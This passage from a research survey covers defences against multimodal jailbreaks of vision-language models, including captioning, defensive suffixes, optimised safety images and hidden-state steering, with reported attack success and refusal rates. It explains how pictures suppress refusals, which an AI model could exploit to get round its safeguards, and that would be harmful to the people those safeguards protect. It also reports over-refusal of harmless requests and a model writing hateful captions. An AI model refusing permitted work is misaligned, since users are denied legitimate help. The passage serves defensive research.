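The table shows attack success rates with Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, as the detector. "Category named" means the detector also received an instruction to reject questions about a stated category of harm, such as illegal activities. Guo and colleagues did not test captions on the first two collections.

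| Test set | Question only | Question, category named | Question and caption | Question and caption, category named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| FigStep | 26.2% | 7.6% | – | – |
| MM-SafetyBench, written text | 77.7% | 48.3% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture with text | 80.1% | 45.9% | 47.0% | 42.1% |
| VLGuard, unsafe pictures | 52.9% | 47.7% | 40.5% | 39.8% |

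A text-only model catches almost everything on VLSafe, where the harm is in the question. In MM-SafetyBench the harm is in the picture, so the question alone is rarely enough and adding a caption makes a big difference. Captions do not help every detector, though. With the larger Llama 3.1-70B, the success rate of written-text images was 87.6% without a caption and 86.7% with one.

Several features of the test make the figures hard to interpret. The instruction named the category of harm, which a real service would not know in advance. The paper also appears to have used all 13 MM-SafetyBench scenarios, including five on which text-only models seldom give the answers that the benchmark counts as safe, so the success rate probably could not have fallen close to zero. The scoring also relied on a list of standard refusal phrases. When Qwen2.5-14B received captions, the measured success rate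 on one part of VLGuard rose from 11.1% to 79.9%, but Guo and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the model was often declining in words that were not on the list.

They also compared the full pipeline with two other defences on LLaVA-1.5. A version of LLaVA fine-tuned for safety gave noticeably less helpful answers to harmless requests, while LLM-Pipeline balanced helpfulness and safety better. Guo and colleagues argue that high scores on these tests are weak evidence for more complicated methods, because an ordinary language model used as a filter already does well on them. They do not present LLM-Pipeline as a better defence to build on.

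Captions themselves can also be harmful or inaccurate. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe certain pictures, it made hateful remarks about a religion in one caption and distorted the history of slavery in another. ECSO captions an image only after the model has flagged its first answer, so ECSO's final step might catch such remarks. A system that shows captions to users would need a separate check.

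### Changing picture and text together

An attacker can combine an optimised image perturbation with a reworded question, so a defence that handles only one leaves the other in place. *BlueSuffix*, from Fudan University, City University of Hong Kong and Singapore Management University, handles both. One component purifies the image, and another uses a language model to rewrite the question without its harmful or deceptive parts. A generator then writes a suffix, a short text added to the end of the question to steer the protected model towards a safe answer.

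The researchers train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out suffixes and training favours those that score higher. The protected model stays unchanged, and the operator needs no access to its internals, so the method could also protect a model offered only through an interface.

*CoDefend* (2025) likewise combines diffusion-based image purification with optimised prompts. It criticises earlier purifiers for degrading images and working poorly against new attacks. It also argues that adversarial training, which trains a model on attack examples, is resource-intensive and mostly protects against known attacks.

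Cleaning an image does not help if the model would fail to refuse even a clean input, and it leaves typographic images intact. Adding a defensive prompt can supply the missing caution in both cases, but the combination has the drawbacks of both methods.

A suffix need not look like a safety instruction to a human reader. *MTMCS-Bench* includes a defence called Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), which adds one learned suffix to every input. The paper's example, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", doesn't mention harm. Like PromptGuard's soft prompt, the suffix is produced by optimisation, so a developer has to judge it by its measured effect and can't easily predict what it will do on another model.

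### Adding an optimised image

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image*, turn the optimised perturbation into a defence. They compute a picture, called a Magic Image, that makes a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones more often. The operator adds it to text-only requests without changing the model's weights, and could use different images for countries with different rules.

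The computation needs two sets of examples. One contains jailbreak prompts that the model had answered, each paired with a refusal as the target. The other contains harmless prompts that the model had refused, each paired with a helpful answer. With $m$ for the image, $T$ for the target answers and $\ell$ for cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the target, the loss is

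$$L(m) = \lambda_1\,\ell(T_{\text{refuse}} \mid x_{\text{jail}}, m) + \lambda_2\,\ell(T_{\text{help}} \mid x_{\text{benign}}, m)$$

with $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$. The optimiser follows the gradient of $L$ to adjust the pixels, as an attacker would, but with the targets exchanged.

The table gives refusal rates, averaged over three sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful and three sets of jailbreak prompts.

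| Model | Harmless prompts, no image | Harmless prompts, Magic Image | Jailbreak prompts, no image | Jailbreak prompts, Magic Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 14.8% | 4.5% | 36.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.5% | 21.2% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 27.5% | 2.9% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

Only LLaVA became much better at refusing jailbreaks. The other two models already refused most of them, and the image mainly reduced their over-refusal, which is still valuable because most defences make over-refusal worse. LLaVA also improved on kinds of handwritten jailbreak that Xia and colleagues had left out of the training set, where refusals rose from 55.0% to 76.5%.

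On LLaVA, training with only the harmless-example half of the loss raised refusals of jailbreaks to 49.4%, and training with only the jailbreak half raised them to 55.8%. Using the two together gave the best result in both respects.

When a user sends a picture, the method instead adds a faint pattern to it, using the same pattern for every picture. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions about pictures, this reduced refusals from 14.7% to 0.3% for LLaVA and from 12.1% to 0% for Qwen2-VL. The paper gives no matching figures for harmful pictures, so these low rates might mean that the model has learned to tell harmless questions from harmful ones, or only that the pattern discourages refusals. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for text-only requests.

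The operator needs access to the model's gradients to compute the image but not to use it. Xia and colleagues also expect little effect on models that give little attention to images.

### Does a picture always weaken refusals?

Xia and colleagues began with an experiment whose results are in tension with ECSO's. They gave LLaVA-1.6-Mistral jailbreak prompts with and without an unoptimised image. Adding a white image raised the refusal rate from 36.7% to 45.3%, and black, grey, random-noise and nature images raised it by smaller amounts. The same images also reduced refusals of harmless prompts, so they made the model slightly better at telling jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

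Weng and colleagues had found that adding a blank image roughly doubled the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that one of their two judges rated harmful. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral have different language models, and the prompts also differed. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral refused only about a third of the jailbreak prompts as plain text, so there were fewer refusals for a picture to suppress. Guo and colleagues found that adding a picture made safe and unsafe instructions less distinct in the same LLaVA-1.6 model's internal features. A picture often seems to disturb refusals, but the evidence doesn't show that it always weakens them. A developer would have to measure the effect before choosing a defence that removes the picture.

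Gou and colleagues describe ECSO as restoring the safety of "pre-aligned" language models, but one of their five models, mPLUG-Owl2, was built on the base version of LLaMA 2, which lacks the chat version's safety training. It still refused nearly all of VLSafe's questions when they were asked without pictures, presumably because it learned to do so during later training. ECSO requires the finished model to refuse harmful text, but the model can learn this at any stage of training.

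Later training can also weaken that habit. When Gou and colleagues used InternLM-XComposer's original language model for ECSO's last step, the harmless rate on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0%. They decided against this version because it requires loading two language models into memory.

### Requests that text-only models answer anyway

ECSO's main results cover eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios. Gou and colleagues left out political lobbying, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions because text-only models did poorly on them, but they give the results in an appendix. The table shows average harmless rates over these five scenarios for three of the models, with the picture and text combined in the last two columns.

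| Model | Text only | Picture, undefended | Picture, with ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.6% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 14.0% | 10.7% | 25.0% |

ECSO has almost no effect on the first two models, as expected if they have no refusals to restore. InternLM-XComposer is a partial exception. ECSO raised its rate on government decisions from 7.4% to 44.3%, although the rate was only 2.7% with text alone. The instruction to be harmless, or the captions, must have made the model more cautious than it is by default.

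The low figures look worse than they are, because "safe" has an unusual meaning in these scenarios. On political topics, a model has to withhold its opinion. On law, money and health, it has to state that it is not certified to give professional advice and warn of the risks, so a sound answer about a tenancy agreement would fail without the disclaimer. Many operators would not want a refusal there. Still, an operator who does want such rules cannot get them by turning images into text, and has to supply them another way, such as in a defensive prompt.

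### Harm that exists only in the combination

Some requests combine harmless text with an ordinary picture but are dangerous when the two are read together. For example, "How do I run faster?" is a reasonable question with a picture of a park, but a worrying one with a picture of a cliff edge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied such cases with MSSBench, which pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe scene. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, with the real pictures and with blank ones instead.

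In ordinary conversation, the model responded correctly to 94.17% of the safe cases and 7.33% of the unsafe ones. With blank pictures, the figures were 94.10% and 7.33%. The model answered nearly everything, whatever the picture showed. The question alone gave it no reason to refuse, so the picture was not suppressing a refusal.

ECSO would probably miss many of these cases. Its first answer would contain ordinary tips on running, and the model would have to detect the cliff while judging them. If it flagged the answer, a caption could help, but only if it mentioned the cliff and the language model recognised the danger. A captioning prompt focused on running technique might leave the cliff out. LLM-Pipeline would depend on its caption in the same way. AdaShield's prompt instructs the model to examine the image, and in Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests it often caught more unsafe cases, but it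 also refused many more harmless ones.

SafeCoDe keeps the picture and adds a caption in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, describes the scene. A judge then uses the question, the caption and the picture to decide whether the situation is safe. During the first few tokens of the answer, the system raises the scores of words that typically begin a refusal if the situation was judged unsafe, and lowers them if it was judged safe.

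SafeCoDe also tries to make the model pay more attention to the scene. It adds random noise to the picture to make a version $\tilde{v}$ with few recognisable details. For each possible next token, it then compares the model's scores $z_t$ for the two versions, given the question $x$ and the answer so far $y_{<t}$:

$$z_t^{\text{cd}} = z_t(v, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z_t(\tilde{v}, x, y_{<t})$$

The adjustment favours tokens whose scores depend on a recognisable scene over tokens that score equally well without one. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and "Sure" scores 4 with both pictures, while "Careful" scores 3 with the cliff and 0.5 with the noise. The adjusted scores are 2 for "Sure" and 2.75 for "Careful", so "Careful" now ranks first.

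This comparison alone raised accuracy on unsafe cases only from 7.33% to 9.51% in conversation. It helped more when the model acted as an assistant in a physical environment, where accuracy rose from 14.51% to 29.11%. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that, on all four models they tested, the full method best combined catching dangers with avoiding unnecessary refusals. However, it relies on a capable outside model to write the caption, whereas ECSO's appeal was that the protected model could do everything itself.

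### Models trained to refuse with pictures

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests that include pictures. *SPA-VL* (2025) provides a large dataset for this purpose and argues that safety training on text leaves the visual side relatively weak, so both sides need training. If such training fully succeeded, pictures would no longer suppress refusals, and ECSO would not be needed to restore them.

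Gou and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is a small test of this. They trained two copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures and questions from VLGuard, with 232 safety examples each. One copy learned from answers written by GPT-4, and the other from answers produced by ECSO. Both also received some ordinary examples to preserve their usefulness. The table gives harmless rates on pictures with text below them.

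| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Without ECSO | With ECSO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 48.8% | 86.4% | 37.6 points |
| Trained on GPT-4's answers | 73.7% | 89.2% | 15.5 points |
| Trained on ECSO's answers | 81.4% | 90.1% | 8.7 points |

ECSO helped less when a model already refused well with a picture present, though even the best-trained copy gained something. The training was light and the model was old, and commercial developers presumably train theirs far more.

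Open models had also improved by the end of 2024 without such a defence. Guo and colleagues measured a FigStep success rate of 65.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32.2% on Qwen2-VL-7B, released in August 2024. On MM-SafetyBench's typographic images, the rates were 87.1% and 60.4%. Many attacks still succeeded on the newer model, but a defence tuned to LLaVA-1.5 had fewer left to prevent there.

These experiments don't settle the matter for the large commercial models of 2026. Blank images caused extra refusals in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, which suggests that a picture can now make a model too cautious as well as not cautious enough. A developer can check a particular model by repeating ECSO's opening comparison, asking the same harmful questions with and without an irrelevant photograph. If the refusal rates are the same, replacing pictures with captions will mostly lose detail and add computing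 time.

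## 2024–2026: correcting the model's internal representation of the input

Replacing an image with a caption restores refusals, but the model can't use any details the caption omits when it answers. Other defences keep the image and try to undo its side effects by changing the model's hidden states, much as SAFREE changes the prompt embeddings in an image generator. These defences rely on an account of how an image alters the hidden states.

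### What a picture does to the hidden states

In November 2024, Guo and colleagues compared how three LLaVA models represent safe and unsafe instructions. The models were LLaVA-1.5, built on the language model Vicuna, and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, built on Mistral and Llama 3. The instructions came from VLGuard, which pairs each safe image with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, so differences between those images could not explain differences between their instructions. The researchers averaged the last-layer features over the whole input and plotted them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together.

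Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate groups in the original language models, and mostly stayed separate in the vision-language models when these received only text. When the models also received a picture, the groups largely overlapped. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on pictures had left the safety training mostly intact, and that the picture in the input was interfering.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because Guo and colleagues judged the overlap by eye and averaging the features across token positions may have produced some of it. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 vectors, which usually come before the question, and later words cannot change the features at earlier positions. If the question has 24 tokens, 96% of the positions in the average have identical features for two instructions about the same picture. The groups could then overlap in the plot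 even if their features were still separate at the last position, from which the model starts its answer.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, looked at that last position. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V the same malicious questions in five forms: with the original photograph, a blank image, a noisy image, a caption instead of an image, and with nothing added. In a plot of the hidden states, the forms with an image were separate from those without one.

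The answers divided in the same way. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely 61.53% of the time with the original photograph, 56.87% with a blank image, 5.52% with a caption and 1.91% with the question alone. A blank image raised the rate of unsafe answers almost as much as the photograph did, so the photograph's content is very unlikely to have been the main cause.

### Forgotten or bypassed?

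Guo and colleagues set out to refute the rival explanation that training on pictures erases some of the language model's safety training, and the VLSafe figures largely rule it out. After being trained on pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 1.91% of the text-only questions unsafely, so erased refusals can account for at most about 2 of the 62 points.

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, once as text and once with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 41.56% of them as text and 0.62% with pictures. Adding pictures explains the drop, but not why the model answered more than half of the requests as text. It may have lost the ability to refuse them when it was trained on pictures, or Vicuna, the language model it was built from, may never have learned to.

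Ordinary training can weaken refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues took models that an existing fine-tuning method had taught to refuse every MM-SafetyBench test request, then trained them on 1,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The average refusal rate fell to 40.25%. Recently added refusals may be easier to erase than those from a language model's original training. However, in Gou and colleagues' test, InternLM-XComposer's original language model also refused more often than the finished model. Training and the picture's effect both seem to be partial explanations, and a defence against the picture's effect can only restore refusals that the model still gives to text.

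The picture might also make a request harder to recognise. To check this, Zhang, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent, and each classified at least 97% of the pairs as matching. However, the prompt printed in the appendix includes only the typed half of the image-text version, which would be a poor basis for comparison. A second check is more convincing because, on average, 92.43% of the answers that were not refusals dealt at least partly with the original request, so the models that gave them had usually picked up the part of the request shown in the picture.

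The problem persists in newer commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.02% of the requests when they were given as text and 57.00% when a picture carried part of the request. Gemini-3-Flash refused 69.03% and 46.91%, respectively.

A picture unrelated to the request seems to have less effect than it did in 2024. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues reported in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026) that adding an unrelated harmless image to a harmful question had little effect on most of the five models they tested, whereas images made for attacks had a large effect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attacks succeeded about 12 percentage points less often when the picture was no longer related to the particular request. The study did not establish the same effect on the other models. A correction that cancels the effect of a blank image may therefore have less to cancel in a current model than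 in LLaVA-1.5.

### Subtracting the shift

The basic correction takes a set of requests with and without images, calculates the average difference between their hidden states and subtracts it from every new image-text input. With $h_i^{\text{img}}$ and $h_i^{\text{text}}$ for the two versions of request $i$, it is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{img}} - h_i^{\text{text}}\right), \qquad h' = h^{\text{img}} - \bar{s}$$

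Suppose the model refuses a request when a single score is 1.0 or above. Adding an image to the calibration requests lowers their scores by 1.3 on average, so the correction adds 1.3 to the score of every input with an image. The scores in the table are invented.

| Input | Score as text | Score with image | Corrected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Refused |
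| Harmless request | 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 | Answered |
| Unusual harmful request | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | Answered |
| Drain-cleaner question | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.1 | Refused |

The first two results are correct. The model fails to refuse the unusual request because the image lowered the score by 2.5, almost twice the average, so the correction is too small. The photograph in the drain-cleaner question lowered the score by only 0.8, so the correction is too large and the model refuses a question it would have answered as text.

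With a single score, adding 1.3 to every image-text input has the same effect as lowering the threshold for such inputs to −0.3. Guo and colleagues' plots suggest that the image mixes harmful and harmless requests together, and if so, this correction cannot separate them. The correction works only if the image moves both groups by similar amounts and the direction that governs refusal for text also governs it when there is an image. The defender must also be able to read and change the model's hidden states.

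### CMRM and ShiftDC

Liu, Shang and colleagues' method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), measures the shift with a meaningless image instead of the user's own. If the system subtracted the whole difference between the question with the user's picture and the question alone, it would simply recover the hidden state for the question alone, and the model would answer as though it had no picture. With $h_o$ for the original input, $h_t$ for the text alone, $h_c$ for the text with a meaningless image and $\alpha$ for the strength, CMRM uses

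$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, a refusal score and a measure of how much image detail it contains. The text alone gives (2.0, 0), the text with a blank image gives (0.7, 0.1), and the text with the real image gives (0.5, 0.9). At $\alpha = 1$, the corrected state is (1.8, 0.8), which restores most of the refusal score and keeps most of the image detail.

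One version of CMRM calculates $h_t - h_c$ separately for each input, which means running the model on two extra versions of the request. The cheaper version uses one stored vector for all inputs, the first principal component of the differences across a dataset. This is the direction along which the differences vary most, and it need not be the average shift. If an image shifted every input by exactly the same amount, the differences would not vary at all, and standard principal component analysis would find no direction. (The paper's last formula subtracts the stored vector, but its derivation and explanation require adding it.)

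Both versions change the hidden state of the last input token in every layer. Restricting the change to layers 5 to 24 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the unsafe rate on VLSafe from 4.32% to 16.94%.

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested CMRM on VLSafe and on 330 jailbreak prompts, each with a related photograph. They set aside a fifth of each collection and combined it with some ordinary examples to calculate the stored vector. The table gives the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B classified as unsafe.

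| Model and test set | No defence | Stored vector | Separate vector for each input | Question without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53% | 5.41% | 3.15% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80% | 4.95% | 0.79% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09% | 1.91% | 1.46% | 4.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak prompts | 21.52% | 8.33% | 4.55% | 12.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreak prompts | 12.42% | 4.92% | 3.03% | 3.03% |
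| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 19.32% | 3.79% | 1.14% | 10.23% |

In several rows, the corrected model is safer with a picture than the uncorrected model is with text alone. Cancelling the picture's effect could at most restore text-only safety, so CMRM must also make the models more inclined to refuse in general.

The correction had little effect on ordinary tasks, changing scores on ScienceQA and on a set of conversations about photographs by between −2.2 and +0.8 points. But neither collection focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a greater tendency to refuse would do the most damage. Liu, Shang and colleagues recommend a strength of about 1.0. At 2.0, the hidden states moved outside their normal range and the answers got worse.

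ShiftDC, another early method, is based on a similar diagnosis. Its developers hold that an image distorts the model's internal assessment of how safe an input is, which they call "safety perception distortion". Zhang, Li and colleagues tested versions of both methods on 772 MM-SafetyBench requests. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate was 38.1% without a defence, 62.1% with CMRM and 63.0% with ShiftDC. These two methods and two others that change hidden states each reduced average scores on MMBench's ordinary questions by between 21% and 32%.

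These results probably understate how well both methods work. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a strength of 2.0, the level at which Liu, Shang and colleagues had seen CMRM fail. They also changed every token in one layer, whereas CMRM changes the last token in all layers. The comparison provides little evidence about which method is better, because their implementation of ShiftDC moves the hidden states along a principal component, as CMRM's stored-vector version does.

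### How regular is the shift?

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested whether one vector works for different requests by calculating it from VLSafe alone and applying it to the jailbreak prompts. The share of unsafe answers fell from 21.52% to 6.06% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 12.42% to 5.45% for the 13B version and from 19.32% to 6.82% for ShareGPT4V. This is good evidence that the shift is similar for differently worded requests. It is weaker evidence that the shift is similar for different kinds of picture, because both collections use ordinary photographs from the same dataset, COCO.

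If the shift were perfectly regular, a separate vector for each input would bring no benefit, but in the table it always helps, most clearly for LLaVA-1.5-13B on VLSafe. But when Liu, Shang and colleagues replaced the VLSafe photographs with blank images, ShareGPT4V answered 5.52% of the questions unsafely with separate vectors and 1.58% with the stored vector.

### Steering that leaves harmless inputs alone

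A stored vector moves every input, harmful or not. In March 2026, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, proposed NullSteer to avoid this. It builds on activation steering, which adds a refusal direction $r$ to the hidden state at a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

NullSteer replaces the fixed $r$ with a change that depends on the input. The developer collects hidden states from harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$, then calculates a projection $P$ that removes every direction in which those states lie, so that $PH_b = 0$. With $\tilde{\Delta}$ for a learned matrix, the correction is

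$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta}\,P\,h$$

Suppose all the collected harmless states lie along the first of two axes, for example at (3, 0) and (5, 0). The projection sets the first number to zero. A new harmless input at (4, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the correction leaves it unchanged. A harmful input at (4, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns into a push towards refusal. A harmless question on an unfamiliar subject, at (4, 0.5), is pushed a quarter as far.

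The guarantee therefore covers the collected examples and combinations of them, but not harmless inputs in general. Zhu and colleagues report that the benefit of adding examples levels off at about eight. Eight examples can protect at most eight of the 5,120 independent directions in LLaVA-1.5-13B's hidden states. If answers to harmless inputs are preserved, the projection can explain only a small part of that. Most of the effect probably comes from $\tilde{\Delta}$, which responds only to directions found in the harmful training examples.

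To learn $\tilde{\Delta}$, Zhu and colleagues use hidden states $H_m$ from malicious inputs and a matrix $R$ of target states from refusals. A further matrix $V$ records how each malicious hidden state changes when they mask the most influential parts of the image. They minimise

$$\lVert \tilde{\Delta}PH_m - R \rVert_F^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \tilde{\Delta}P \rVert_F^2 + \beta\,\lVert \tilde{\Delta}PH_m - V \rVert_F^2$$

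The first term moves malicious inputs towards refusal, and the second keeps the correction small. Zhu and colleagues say that the third discourages harmful directions, but as printed it pulls the correction towards $V$, so a minus sign is probably missing. Removing the third term made little difference, raising the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 7.32% to 8.36%.

The main tests used optimised perturbations. Zhu and colleagues made 16 attack images to build the correction and 30 to test it, and combined the test images with 110 harmful prompts. The table gives attack success rates for perturbations of unlimited size. ASTRA, published in 2025, also steers hidden states, using directions calculated from attack images.

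| Model | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer | Ordinary image, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.64% | 9.09% | 7.32% | 24.55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.36% | 15.45% | 13.25% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.64% | 12.43% | 10.25% | 13.64% |

NullSteer beat ASTRA by about two prompts in 110. Both defences made MiniGPT-4 safer with an attack image than the undefended model was with an ordinary one, so they add refusals as well as restoring those the attack suppressed.

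The results on harmless requests are more distinctive. On XSTest, a set of safe instructions that resemble unsafe ones, scores rose slightly on all three models, for example from 73.60 to 74.50 on Qwen2-VL. Changes in MM-Vet scores ranged from −1.42 to +1.65 points. NullSteer also barely increased the time per token, which rose from 27.43 to 27.66 milliseconds on Qwen2-VL.

A correction learned from perturbation attacks reduced the success rate of typographic image attacks from 43.75% to 11.57% on MiniGPT-4 and from 22.50% to 5.80% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 38.75% to 32.53% on Qwen2-VL. The two kinds of attack evidently shift the hidden states differently, at least in Qwen2-VL.

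### Does the refusal direction for text work with pictures?

In an August 2026 paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this assumption directly. They averaged the model's hidden states for safe text prompts and for unsafe ones it had refused, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction, $\hat{d}$. Next, they pushed the hidden states of 20 safe inputs along $\hat{d}$, using a binary search to find the smallest push that made the model refuse each one. The median of these pushes, $\tau$, marks the refusal boundary. They measured $\tau$ separately for text and image-text inputs but used the same $\hat{d}$ for both.

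Next, they applied a push of size $\tau$ to 50 harmless image-text inputs. The models refused 68% to 92% of them. Pushes of the same size in the opposite direction led the models to refuse at most 8%, and pushes at right angles to $\hat{d}$ at most 18%.

Some of the effect follows from the method, because a median push should by definition make the model refuse about half of the inputs. More importantly, a direction calculated entirely from text could make the model refuse inputs with pictures. The earlier plots had shown only that hidden states and refusals changed together, but here the researchers changed the hidden states and observed the effect on refusals.

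The boundary also predicts fairly well how often each model refuses. The table compares the share of unsafe requests that each model refused with the share whose hidden states lay beyond the boundary.

| Model | Text, refused | Text, beyond boundary | With image, refused | With image, beyond boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 31.89% | 0.62% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 30.35% | 31.79% | 4.01% | 0.01% |
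| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 91.56% | 49.79% | 42.59% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 88.99% | 49.28% | 51.85% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that these models can still refuse, but that pictures move unsafe requests to the wrong side of the boundary. This fits the data well. The conclusion covers only harms that the language model learned to refuse as text. They exclude harms that exist only in an image, such as explicit pictures, because the model may have no earlier refusal to reactivate.

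### Moving unsafe inputs across the boundary

Their defence, MMAligner, trains the model to place unsafe image-text inputs on the refusing side. It works on one layer, the one in which safe and refused unsafe text prompts differ most. With $e(x)$ for the hidden state of input $x$ and $\mu$ for the average over safe image-text inputs, the distance beyond the boundary is

$$\delta(x) = \langle e(x) - \mu,\ \hat{d}\,\rangle - \tau$$

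A negative $\delta$ means that the input has not reached the boundary. The training loss for unsafe inputs, written here with the paper's weights, is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = 0.5\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\delta})\big] + 0.05\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \delta)^2\big]$$

The first term penalises inputs that fall short of the boundary, and the second penalises those that go too far past it. The loss is about 1.06 for an input 2 units short of the boundary, 0.20 for one 1.2 units past it, and 1.25 for one 5 units past it. The two terms balance at about 1.2 units past the boundary, so training should gather unsafe inputs there.

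A second loss keeps the hidden states of safe image-text inputs close to their original values, and training alternates between the two losses. This is the main difference from subtracting a shift. In the earlier example, the unusual request at −1.0 needed a push, while the drain-cleaner question at −0.2 needed none. A single vector cannot push one without pushing the other, but a trained model can learn to treat them differently if its training examples are similar enough to them.

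Training adjusts a small set of added weights using 200 pairs of requests and takes about six minutes on a graphics card. The trained model needs no extra computation to answer.

On the 772 MM-SafetyBench test requests, MMAligner raised the average refusal rate from 38.1% to 99.81%. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, classified at least 99.87% of each model's answers as harmless, up from between 61.40% and 90.03%, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of general ability, MMBench and MMStar, fell by about 1.1% and about 1.6% respectively.

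Zhang, Li and colleagues instructed their judge to count cautions, redirections and bare descriptions of the picture as refusals. In their examples, the trained LLaVA-NeXT responds to two harmful requests by describing the picture, which is safe but unhelpful as an explanation to the user. The refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5 without the defence are inconsistent. It refused 0.62% of the full set of 972 requests, or about six, but 25.39% of the 772 test requests drawn from that set, or about 196. The two measurements must have used different settings or criteria.

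MMAligner did less well on SaLAD, a collection of everyday safety situations not used in training. It raised the models' average refusal rate there from 23.75% to 75.00%.

After training, the refusal rate on harmless image-text inputs never exceeded 3.33%. The paper's harmless examples, on subjects such as economic growth and vaccination, are easy to tell from the harmful ones. A harmless question about a dangerous product, such as drain cleaner, would be a harder test.

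MMAligner's performance depends heavily on the balance between the two penalties. Halving the weight on the second penalty left the average refusal rate at 99.92% but reduced the MMBench score from 70.70 to 63.78. Doubling the original weight raised the score to 71.36 but lowered the refusal rate to 88.23%. A developer who adapts MMAligner to another model would have to retune this weight.

### Rounding the features, or steering the words

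*Q-MLLM* (NDSS 2026) intervenes earlier by quantising the visual features, which means replacing each one with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the entries were 0, 1 and 2, a feature of 1.1 would become 1. It would still become 1 if a perturbation raised it to 1.3, but it would become 2 if the perturbation raised it to 1.6.

Rounding alone should do little against an openly harmful picture, which has no delicate pattern to destroy. The subject remains recognisable after rounding, so the model still has to identify and refuse it. Good results against perturbations would also need to be interpreted cautiously, because rounding can hide gradients from an attacker.

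Immune, a method from 2025, changes the choice of tokens instead of the hidden states. At each step of the answer, it adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens using a second model trained to rate safety. It does not need a regular shift or a refusal direction, but it can produce a refusal only if a suitable token is among those candidates.

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran Immune with two candidates per step. The average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 38.1% without a defence to 30.0%, but Llama Guard classified more of the answers as harmless on three of the four models. On LLaVA-NeXT, the harmless share rose from 72.28% to 86.14%. Immune seems to have made answers milder more often than it turned them into refusals. It added about 80 milliseconds per input.

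### Who can apply these corrections

CMRM and NullSteer change a model's hidden states while it runs, and MMAligner changes its weights, so all three require access to the model's internals. Their published tests used open models. The measurements on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash show that commercial models also refuse less often when given pictures, but not whether the same correction would work on them.

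Anyone who runs an open model can leave out CMRM or NullSteer, just as they can leave out PromptGuard's soft prompt. MMAligner is harder to remove once its changes are part of the weights, though a user could go back to an earlier copy of the model or train it further. Training the models with MMAligner on 1,000 ordinary LLaVA examples lowered their average refusal rate from 99.81% to 83.00%, even though the training was not intended to remove the defence.

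## 2024–2026: what common tests and informed attackers showed

Developers usually test a defence on models, attacks and judges they choose themselves, so two equally good defences can have very different success rates. A shared test keeps all three constant. In August 2024, Weng and colleagues released MMJ-Bench, which they describe as the first public benchmark for both jailbreak attacks on vision-language models and defences against them.

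### Four defences against the same attacks

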